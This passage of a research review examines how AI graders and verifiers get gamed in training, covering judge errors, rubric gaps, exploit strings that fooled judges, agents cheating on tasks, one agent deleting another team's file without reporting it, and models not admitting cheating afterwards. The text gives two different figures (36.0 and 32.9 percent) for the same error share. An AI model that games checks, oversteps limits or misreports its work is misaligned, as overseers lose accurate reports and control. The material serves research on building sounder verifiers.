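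The exploitation rate is expensive to compute because it needs three frontier-model verdicts on every criterion, so the researchers also tried a measure that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In each run, this gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, when the judge's own scores gave no reason to stop training.

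### How a judge credits what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The sentences fell into three groups of similar size.

One medical criterion required the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The table pairs it with a criterion for the five-seeds task: "Reports mean test accuracy for the new method and the baseline over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference." The answers in the table are invented to show each kind of error.

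| Error | Share of wrong credits | Pregnancy answer | Five-seeds report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass." (Nothing about dilution.) | Gives both accuracies over five seeds but no interval |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | "A mild drop in hemoglobin is normal in pregnancy." | "The gain over the baseline was statistically significant." |
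| Imprecise match, often on topic instead of claim | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the volume and composition of the blood." | Explains at length why single runs mislead and why intervals matter, without reporting one |

The most common failure, at 32.9 percent, was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement. In one case, the criterion asked for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the judge gave full credit for several relevant examples. In another, the judge found the required recommendation but didn't check for the required reason. Matching on broad topic alone accounted for 21.1 percent.

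The string critic would have judged the second row of the table correctly. It would reject "The gain over the baseline was statistically significant" because the sentence doesn't contain "95% CI". A model judge may treat the sentence as if it reported repeated runs and an interval, because people usually establish significance that way. The background knowledge that lets it accept "seeds 0 to 4" also lets it fill in what the worker left out.

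Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a coding example, condensed from a real case, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* An assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked this criterion as met because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets in general, even though its explanation had paraphrased the hidden rule.

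Judges can also reward features outside their grading criteria, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a chosen feature appeared. In six of eight settings, the model's total score kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus. The experiment shows how much harm such a preference can do, but not how strong these preferences are in real judges.

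### How far stronger judges help

There is good evidence that using a better judge helps. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on 2,458 criteria that people had labeled by hand. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks correctly. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7, and the human labelers averaged 94.5. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 51.6, where random guessing would score about 50. On records of coding agents, which run to about 49,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the humans 90.5.

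However, Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that were ambiguous, unverifiable, or made up of several independent conditions. This was sensible for a test of judges, because people can't label vague criteria consistently. But criteria with several conditions were behind the largest group of errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' data, so judges will probably make more errors on a rubric full of them than they did in Peng and colleagues' test.

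The strong judge in the training runs also made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions, and these hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are fundamental to rubric grading and not blind spots of one model. They may be right, but a more modest explanation is that the mix of errors could reflect how people and models write rubrics as much as how models read them. If a large share of the criteria have two parts, any judge that makes mistakes will make many of them on two-part criteria.

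It's also unclear how many of the strong judge's remaining "errors" are really errors. The researchers compared their judges with human experts on about 3,200 criterion-level labels in each field, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while they scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Requiring all three panel members to agree gave 80.5 and 80.3, no real improvement on a single member. So when the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, the panel isn't clearly right. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts (76.3 and 74.5) and HealthBench confirmed the decline.

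Language-model judges' mistakes are correlated, so using three judges instead of one helps much less than it would if they erred independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Agreement among judges is still some evidence that they are right. In *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges apply individual criteria, four judges were right 96.6 percent of the time when they agreed unanimously. But judges agree most readily on easy criteria, and how informative their agreement is depends on the question. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on the same items. The models agreed with the humans 88 percent as much as the humans agreed with each other on task quality, but only 58 and 66 percent as much on two more subjective rubrics.

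Recent judges can also be misled by a convenient cue even when they have the evidence. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four such judges to check answers that cited an internet standard. The error to find was that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions they also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. For a deleted entry, the line listed the old document as still in force.

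| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught when the record lacked the entry (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Most of the missed answers passed without any comment. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the answers it had stopped catching, but the warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated without replacing. Every document that drew such an alarm when the judges had only the texts had a title nearly identical to its update's. The judges seem to have taken similar titles as evidence that one document had replaced the other, though this comes from an unplanned analysis of 48 cases in a single collection. A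 simple lookup in the damaged record would have caught none of the 24, and Gemini caught one with both documents to read.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still approve poor work if the rubric omits something that matters. This problem is separate from the judge errors discussed so far, and Mahmoud and colleagues test for each. They look for judge error by changing the judge while keeping the rubric, and for gaps in the rubric by having the same judges evaluate without it.

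In the second comparison, the three panel models compared answers from the original model with answers from the model trained on medical questions under the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

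The rubrics' contents suggest why. The researchers had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer, or a style of formatting. Only 8.6 percent rewarded it for being free of errors or other unwanted content. With these weights, adding text is almost as unlikely to lower the score under a perfect judge as under a presence check, because only the criteria about errors and unwanted content can reliably penalize additions.

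The trained model's answers grew accordingly, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It more often met some criteria that are very easy to meet, such as including safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Specific factual assertions, which made up about half the total weight, rose only from 21.1 to 33.7 percent. The model met the criteria about errors and unwanted content slightly less often, falling from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Longer answers contained more false claims, but also more claims overall, and meeting more of the presence criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims. The evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet rebalanced the weights and trained again to see whether the effect goes away.

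The reversal also depends on the instructions the judges had once the rubric was gone. They were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer, which favors the untrained model's shorter answers. By HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the trained model had improved considerably. The two standards differ on whether a long, thorough answer with a few mistakes is better than a short, accurate one, and a patient might reasonably want either. The result does show that a near-correct reading of the rubric left much of that choice open. The better judge still helped, since overall quality dropped by 0.95 points under the strong medical judge and 2.26 under the weak one.

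Some grading faults come from the rubric as well as the judge. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets unchanged. One attempt writes the right formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet. Two careful judges can disagree about whether this breaks the criterion "no other sheet is modified", because the criterion doesn't specify whether restyling counts as modification. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, identifies other faults, including missing criteria, items that bundle separate requirements, and items that ask the judge to check a fact without supplying anything to check it against. These faults would need different repairs in the five-seeds task.

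| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The report says it computed no interval, and the judge marks the interval as present | A more accurate judge |
| Missing criterion | Nothing asks whether test examples leaked into the training data | Add the criterion |
| Bundled criterion | One item covers the seeds, the baseline and the interval | Split it into three |
| Vague criterion | "Uses enough seeds" | State the number |
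| Nothing to check against | "Compares with the best published method" | Name the method and the date |

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a probe to predict judges' verdicts from the rubric text alone, and the probe did better than chance. A high pass rate may therefore owe as much to the wording of the criteria as to the quality of the work. The result doesn't prove that judges ignore the answers, because some criteria are so easy that nearly every answer meets them, and a person who knew the subject could also guess those verdicts better than chance.

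Adding criteria to a rubric catches only the problems somebody has thought of. A rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. A general item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers them all in principle, but to apply it the judge has to know which statements are incorrect, and it can't learn that from the answer's text. Likewise, the invented five-seeds report meets every criterion about what a report should state, so even a judge that reads it without error will pass it.

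## How workers come to exploit a verifier's criteria

A worker games a verifier when it raises the verifier's score without doing better at the task. The invented five-seeds report is an obvious case, but a worker can also game a verifier unintentionally, by misreading the task or repeating a habit that training has rewarded. The verifier passes the work in all of these cases. Researchers call gaming "reward hacking" when it happens during training.

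Workers come to exploit a verifier's criteria mainly by training on its score, by retrying until an output passes, and by reading or guessing the criteria.

Workers need to know the least about a verifier when they learn to exploit its criteria through training. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic learned to write the trigger words without seeing a description of the verifier.

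Retrying can get bad work past a verifier even if the worker learns nothing between attempts. A pipeline that sends work back until it passes accepts the first version that gets through, so each retry is another chance for a flaw in the verifier to let bad work pass. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, in which an automated attacker tried to get wrong fixes past the tests. It succeeded on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks in one attempt and on 28.5 percent when it could keep trying. Ordinary workers aren't trying to submit wrong fixes, so these figures measure how many tasks are open to a false pass, not how often one occurs.

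A worker can also read the criterion in its instructions or guess it from the kind of task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Developers keep shared records so that agents can build on each other's work, but they also show agents what gets past the verifier.

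These routes can combine. A model may pick up a shortcut in training and later use it on a verifier it has never met.

### Which flaw a model finds

A judge may have a dozen flaws, and a model in training usually exploits one or two of them. The obvious guess is that it will find the flaw the judge falls for most often. Lyu and colleagues tested a different prediction, based on a quantity they call exposure:

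Exposure = N × p × f

Let N be the number of answers the model writes in each training step, p the share of those answers that consist of a given pattern, such as a lone bracket, and f the share of such answers that the judge accepts. Exposure, N × p × f, is the expected number of rewards given to answers with that pattern per step. It is zero if the model never writes the pattern or the judge always rejects it.

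Two of their runs show how this works. Each step had 256 answers, and the researchers had made two patterns more common before each run.

| Judge | Pattern | Model writes it (p) | Judge accepts it (f) | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | A bare claim that the answer is correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
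| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

For the bracket, 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 is about 4.3. A developer who looked only at the judge would have wrongly expected the first run to go to "Thought process:" first, because the judge accepted it more often. Looking only at the model would have led to a wrong prediction about the second run, that it would go to the fake system message first.

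In the first run, "Thought process:" did eventually replace the bracket, by step 300. Training rewards an answer for scoring above the average of its group. Once most answers in a group are brackets, the average is close to the bracket's acceptance rate, so writing another bracket gains little. A pattern that the judge accepts more often, such as "Thought process:", still scores above the average. Exposure measured before training predicts which flaw the model exploits first, but not which one it ends up exploiting.

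The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems with whole-number answers, in 36 runs with seven judges. The judge's verdict was the model's only reward. The researchers tracked 14 known patterns. The model almost never wrote any of them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on correct answers mixed with the patterns, each making up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next evaluation.

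The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-pass rate in 6, and the highest frequency in 2. Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-pass rate in predicting whether the model will exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the false-pass rate.

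All 12 cases came from hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight tries, rather than easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. This happened because training compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, perhaps only the empty answer out of eight passes, so it scores far above the average and training strengthens it a great deal. On an easy problem, most of the honest answers pass too, so the empty answer scores only slightly above the average. Early in training, an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Still, models are most likely to learn a shortcut on tasks they can't yet do, which are also the ones developers most want to train on.

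A judge's accuracy on real answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. Of two related judges, one graded 97.9 percent of the model's real answers correctly and the other 93.3 percent. Models exploited the more accurate judge in all three hard runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge also accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63 percent of problems, while the other did so on 13 percent.

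This gap is much smaller in newer judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B readily accepted only the bracket, on 84.7 percent of problems. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of problems, "True" on 0.4 percent, and no other string. The researchers didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because its highest exposure would have been below 0.17, and no pattern with an exposure under 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

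The study was limited to one small model trained for 300 steps. In most runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs planted only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples in total, and in all six, exposure predicted which one the model exploited first. In three runs without planting, the model exploited nothing. The experiment therefore shows which pattern the model exploits when several are available, but gives little evidence of how often such patterns arise unaided. One did arise unaided when Zhao and colleagues' own training run collapsed into "Thought Process:".

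The string critic in the five-seeds task passes every bad report that contains the required strings (f = 1), so exposure depends only on how often the worker writes those strings without doing the work.

### When the true score is known

Researchers normally can't measure how far a verifier's score has drifted from the truth, because they would need a perfect verifier to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each action had ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to run the policy on every combination and work out which features decided each case.

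The true score is the F1 score of an explanation's precision (the share of its cited features that decide the case) and recall (the share of the deciding features that it cites), with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features decide a case, an explanation that cites only those three scores 1 before any deductions. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

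The researchers then built worse verifiers and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each one, while separately scoring every answer with the exact program. One verifier rewarded only recall. It gives both of those explanations full marks, and citing more features can never lower the score, which makes it the study's closest match to a presence check. Another rewarded sufficiency, meaning that the cited features are enough to settle the decision whatever the others are, so citing extra features can't lower that score either.

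Each verifier's selection error was measured before training. This is how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations with different true scores, with a tie counting as half an error. A perfect verifier scores 0, and choosing at random scores 0.5 on average. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training (one or two runs) |
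|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Recall alone | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Each cited feature misread 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Similar features confused | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One policy rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |

At the end of training, the recall verifier gave the model a score of 0.974 on new policies, but its true score was 0.692. In its first run, the sufficiency verifier reported 0.940, although true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Both models had learned to pad. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got shorter, so a limit on length would not have caught the padding.

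The 0.039 fall under the recall verifier could be partly chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.02. The improvement the model missed was larger. With the exact score as its reward, the same model gained 0.11 in one run and 0.17 in the other. A developer watching only the recall verifier would have seen near-perfect scores and had no reason to suspect either the fall or the missed improvement.

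Some inaccurate verifiers did no harm. By the end of training, the verifier with a missing policy rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, but the models trained on it did as well as those trained on the exact score. This happened because training uses the differences between scores within a group. Suppose four answers deserve 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the verifier gives them 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. After the training program subtracts each set's average, both sets become +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so the model learns the same thing from either. The model learns the wrong thing when the verifier puts answers in the wrong order, and selection error measures how often that happens. A model judge in the study also ranked explanations well (its selection error on the training policies was 0.090), and the single model trained on it ended at 0.865, level with the models trained on the exact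 score.

Selection error alone doesn't determine how much a verifier damages the model, though. The verifier that checked only the decision had the worst selection error in the table, but it did less damage than the sufficiency verifier because the model learned almost nothing from it. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so whole groups got the same reward, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. The verifier that misread features penalized good explanations at random. This wasted effort and lowered true quality, but the model didn't learn to pad its explanations or game the verifier in any other way. After adjusting for the number of steps that produced a learning signal, the researchers estimate that verifiers that scored too high did roughly 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as those that scored too low, with an interval from 1.7 to 7.3.

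The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, hardware and settings, and with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repeats, but the losses were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference. One repeat suggests that the worker has to be good enough to find the flaw. Phi-3.5-mini suffered no measurable harm when it started from a true score of 0.672, but lost 0.087 when it started from 0.764.

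A model that has learned to pad its explanations can also keep doing so on a new task. When the model trained on sufficiency explained decisions from real access-control policies, it cited nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest of all the versions tested, but its F1 score was nominally the highest because citing features indiscriminately happened to score well on those policies. An evaluator who looked only at F1 could have picked the gamed model as the best.

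### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

The models in those experiments were small, and the researchers had chosen the flaws. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in finished commercial models. They gave each model descriptions of several trains, labelled by whether they travel east, and asked it to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A correct rule can be written in many ways, so the usual verifier applies the submitted rule to the same trains and checks that it gives each one the right label.

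A model can satisfy that verifier without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on. Every label is correct, but the answer can't classify a new train. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, changed nothing else, and checked the same answer again. A rule such as "carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

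Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. On the hardest level, GPT-5 nano submitted 184 shortcuts and solved only 3 percent of the tasks properly. GPT-5 mini, set to reason at length, submitted 59 shortcuts and solved 44 percent. The full GPT-5 submitted one and solved half. Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o solved almost none of the hardest tasks, but they submitted no shortcuts at any level, and the standard verifier caught all their failures.

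More reasoning made the problem worse. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini submitted no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks. It submitted 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. But it also solved far more tasks properly with more reasoning, so a developer would not want to lower the setting just to reduce shortcuts.

The researchers attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers because only models trained that way produced them. However, they presume how OpenAI trained its models. The open Olmo models provide cleaner but mixed evidence. Olmo-3 32B had this training and submitted no shortcuts, while Olmo-3.1 32B had more of it and submitted 13.

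A controlled experiment gives stronger causal evidence. The team trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model on the train tasks, one with the usual verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains. In the copy trained with the usual verifier, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. In the other copy, the two scores stayed together. This shows that training with the usual verifier can lead a model to learn the shortcut, at least for one small model on one kind of puzzle.

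GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, each identified by name. The researchers see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the task asked for a rule and a model that was only trying to follow the format would write the same thing. Whether or not the model meant to hide anything, someone skimming the output would be more likely to accept a list written this way.

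### How much error training can tolerate

Other researchers have argued that verifier errors matter much less than these results suggest. The best-known case is *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier, and deliberately corrupted the test results. The main experiment sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. With reversals in up to 20 percent of groups, the model's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of its score with a clean verifier. At 30 percent it was about two points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the one- and two-point differences, and at 20 percent the true loss could be nearly three points.

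Training can still work when results are sometimes reversed, because the average push on the model can still point in the right direction. In a group of four answers with one passing, reversing the results changes the passing answer's training score from +0.75 to −0.75 and the others' from −0.25 to +0.25. If this happens with probability p, the average push is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times the correct one. At 20 percent, it is 0.6 times as strong and still points in the right direction. At 50 percent, the average push is zero.

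That argument assumes that the errors are random and that the program draws new ones each time the model sees the problem. A wrong answer that passes once will probably fail the next time, so the model has nothing to learn from it. Random errors do more damage when they change the order within a group. Reversing individual test results 10 percent of the time lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing 10 percent of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Arunkumar and colleagues' noisy verifier did more damage still, but its errors were also more frequent, because misreading each of ten features 15 percent of the time affects about 80 percent of explanations.

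Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the unit tests with two model judges, and those results look much more like the other cases in this section. With a 30B judge, the model's best score was 0.871. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Gaming is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause, because each judge had only one run and the judges differ in several ways.

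Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors on the same arithmetic task. Random errors mostly just delayed training, and so did some extreme systematic rejections. When one verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. False passes were worse, because once a model can trigger a pass at will, training no longer rewards it for improving.

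The rate of false passes did not predict how much harm they did. One verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and training levelled off too early. The researchers then made it stricter by accepting near misses on only one side. The results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the verifier now pushed the model steadily in one direction, toward answers that were too high or too low. A developer who chose between the two verifiers by their initial false-pass rates would have picked the more damaging one.

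A weak real-world test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, a kind of error that neither side of this debate had planted. Even so, the worker may never learn to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 tasks, rewarding some runs with the original tests (about three per task) and others with a much larger set (about 105 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new problems, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

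The wrong programs came from ordinary errors that the tests missed, not from learned exploitation of the tests. For one model, an audit of all 2,821 rewarded false passes found that about 48 percent were real bugs, while the rest included cases where the larger test set was wrong. The rate of false passes did not rise from its level in the first training steps, and the untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. So the verifier overstated the model's ability, but training against it did little to make the model worse. Zhang limits the finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, and a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

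Gupta and Joshi's survey explains most of these conflicting results by whether the worker can find and reproduce the verifier's errors. Persistent errors that the worker can't use have much the same effect as random ones. This explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. A presence check makes the same errors every time, and a worker can trigger them by writing a few words, so by this account the findings on tolerable noise give no reason to trust it.

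### How often current agents cheat

Most of the models in these studies are small or old, and leading developers now work to suppress this behavior. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

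| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the risk of gaming in a pipeline now depends heavily on which model does the work.

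Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a verifier. It includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This counted as cheating even though the agent didn't have to fool a verifier. The definition may also miss some failures, so a low cheating rate doesn't show that a model's reports are free of unsupported numbers or honest mistakes that happen to satisfy a weak check.

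Rates also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher rates in its cybersecurity tests, where it counts any banned or out-of-scope shortcut to the goal as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. AISI tested earlier models on harder and more adversarial tasks, so the gap between the two sets of figures is weak evidence of whether agents have improved.

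The institute also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, because even when they acknowledged an action, they often described it as allowed. A misunderstanding is as much of a problem as a lie for a developer who hopes the worker will report its own shortcuts.

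## When a model grades its own work, and what a pass is worth

In self-grading, the model or agent that produced an output also judges it. Almost every agent does some of this, because it has to decide when it has finished. The independence of the judgment depends on what the grader and the worker have in common.

| Degree | What the grader shares with the worker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same context | The model, the conversation and every conclusion reached in it | An agent runs its own tests before it stops |
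| Same model, fresh context | The model, but not the conversation | The charging-station verifier, a new copy of the worker's model |
| Same family | A developer and probably much of the training | Qwen3.7-Plus checks Qwen3.7-Max |
| Different family | Less, but seldom nothing | Qwen3.7-Plus checks GLM-5.2 |

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most models probably learned from similar data or from each other's outputs.

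In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and factual recall. The models then marked answers as correct or incorrect, including their own, those of models in the same family, and those of models in other families. The researchers used these verdicts to calculate how much a solver would gain if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from the same family, and largest across families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

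Staying in the same context can also bias the grade, because models rate their own earlier output more favorably than identical output attributed to another model, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026).

### Why a second look repeats the mistake

A worker that has misread the task will usually write tests based on the same misreading. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of 17 checking designs supplied the log-file example at the start, also report a run of that task without a critic. The worker's expression for finding dates passed 32 of its own tests and failed one. The worker decided that the test was wrong, changed the expected result, and finished with 39 passes and no failures. It may well have been right about that test, which depended on whether a space counts as an alphanumeric character. But it had assumed throughout that the IP address comes before the date, and the benchmark's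 grader failed the expression.

A worker's tests can also be limited to the cases it considered when writing the solution. In another task, a worker had to translate a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. It compared the two versions on valid and invalid transactions, found that the output files matched, and reported success, but the grader found a mismatch. In a second run, a separate critic tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which COBOL's unsigned field leaves out, so its output file was one character too long. The worker fixed the formatting and passed.

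When the same model writes and checks an answer, its weaknesses matter less on some tasks than on others. A model that struggles to solve a Sudoku can still check a finished grid row by row. But a model that has learned a false claim lacks the knowledge needed to check it. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual recall.

In 2023, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* had models critique and revise their own work, and another paper that year was titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Many models now check themselves while solving a problem. When Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check", they found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. They suspect this is why asking the newer models for another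 check adds so little.

### How far models favor their own output

A model may also simply like its own answers. To test this, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told who wrote them. The measure of self-preference for an answer is

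Rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

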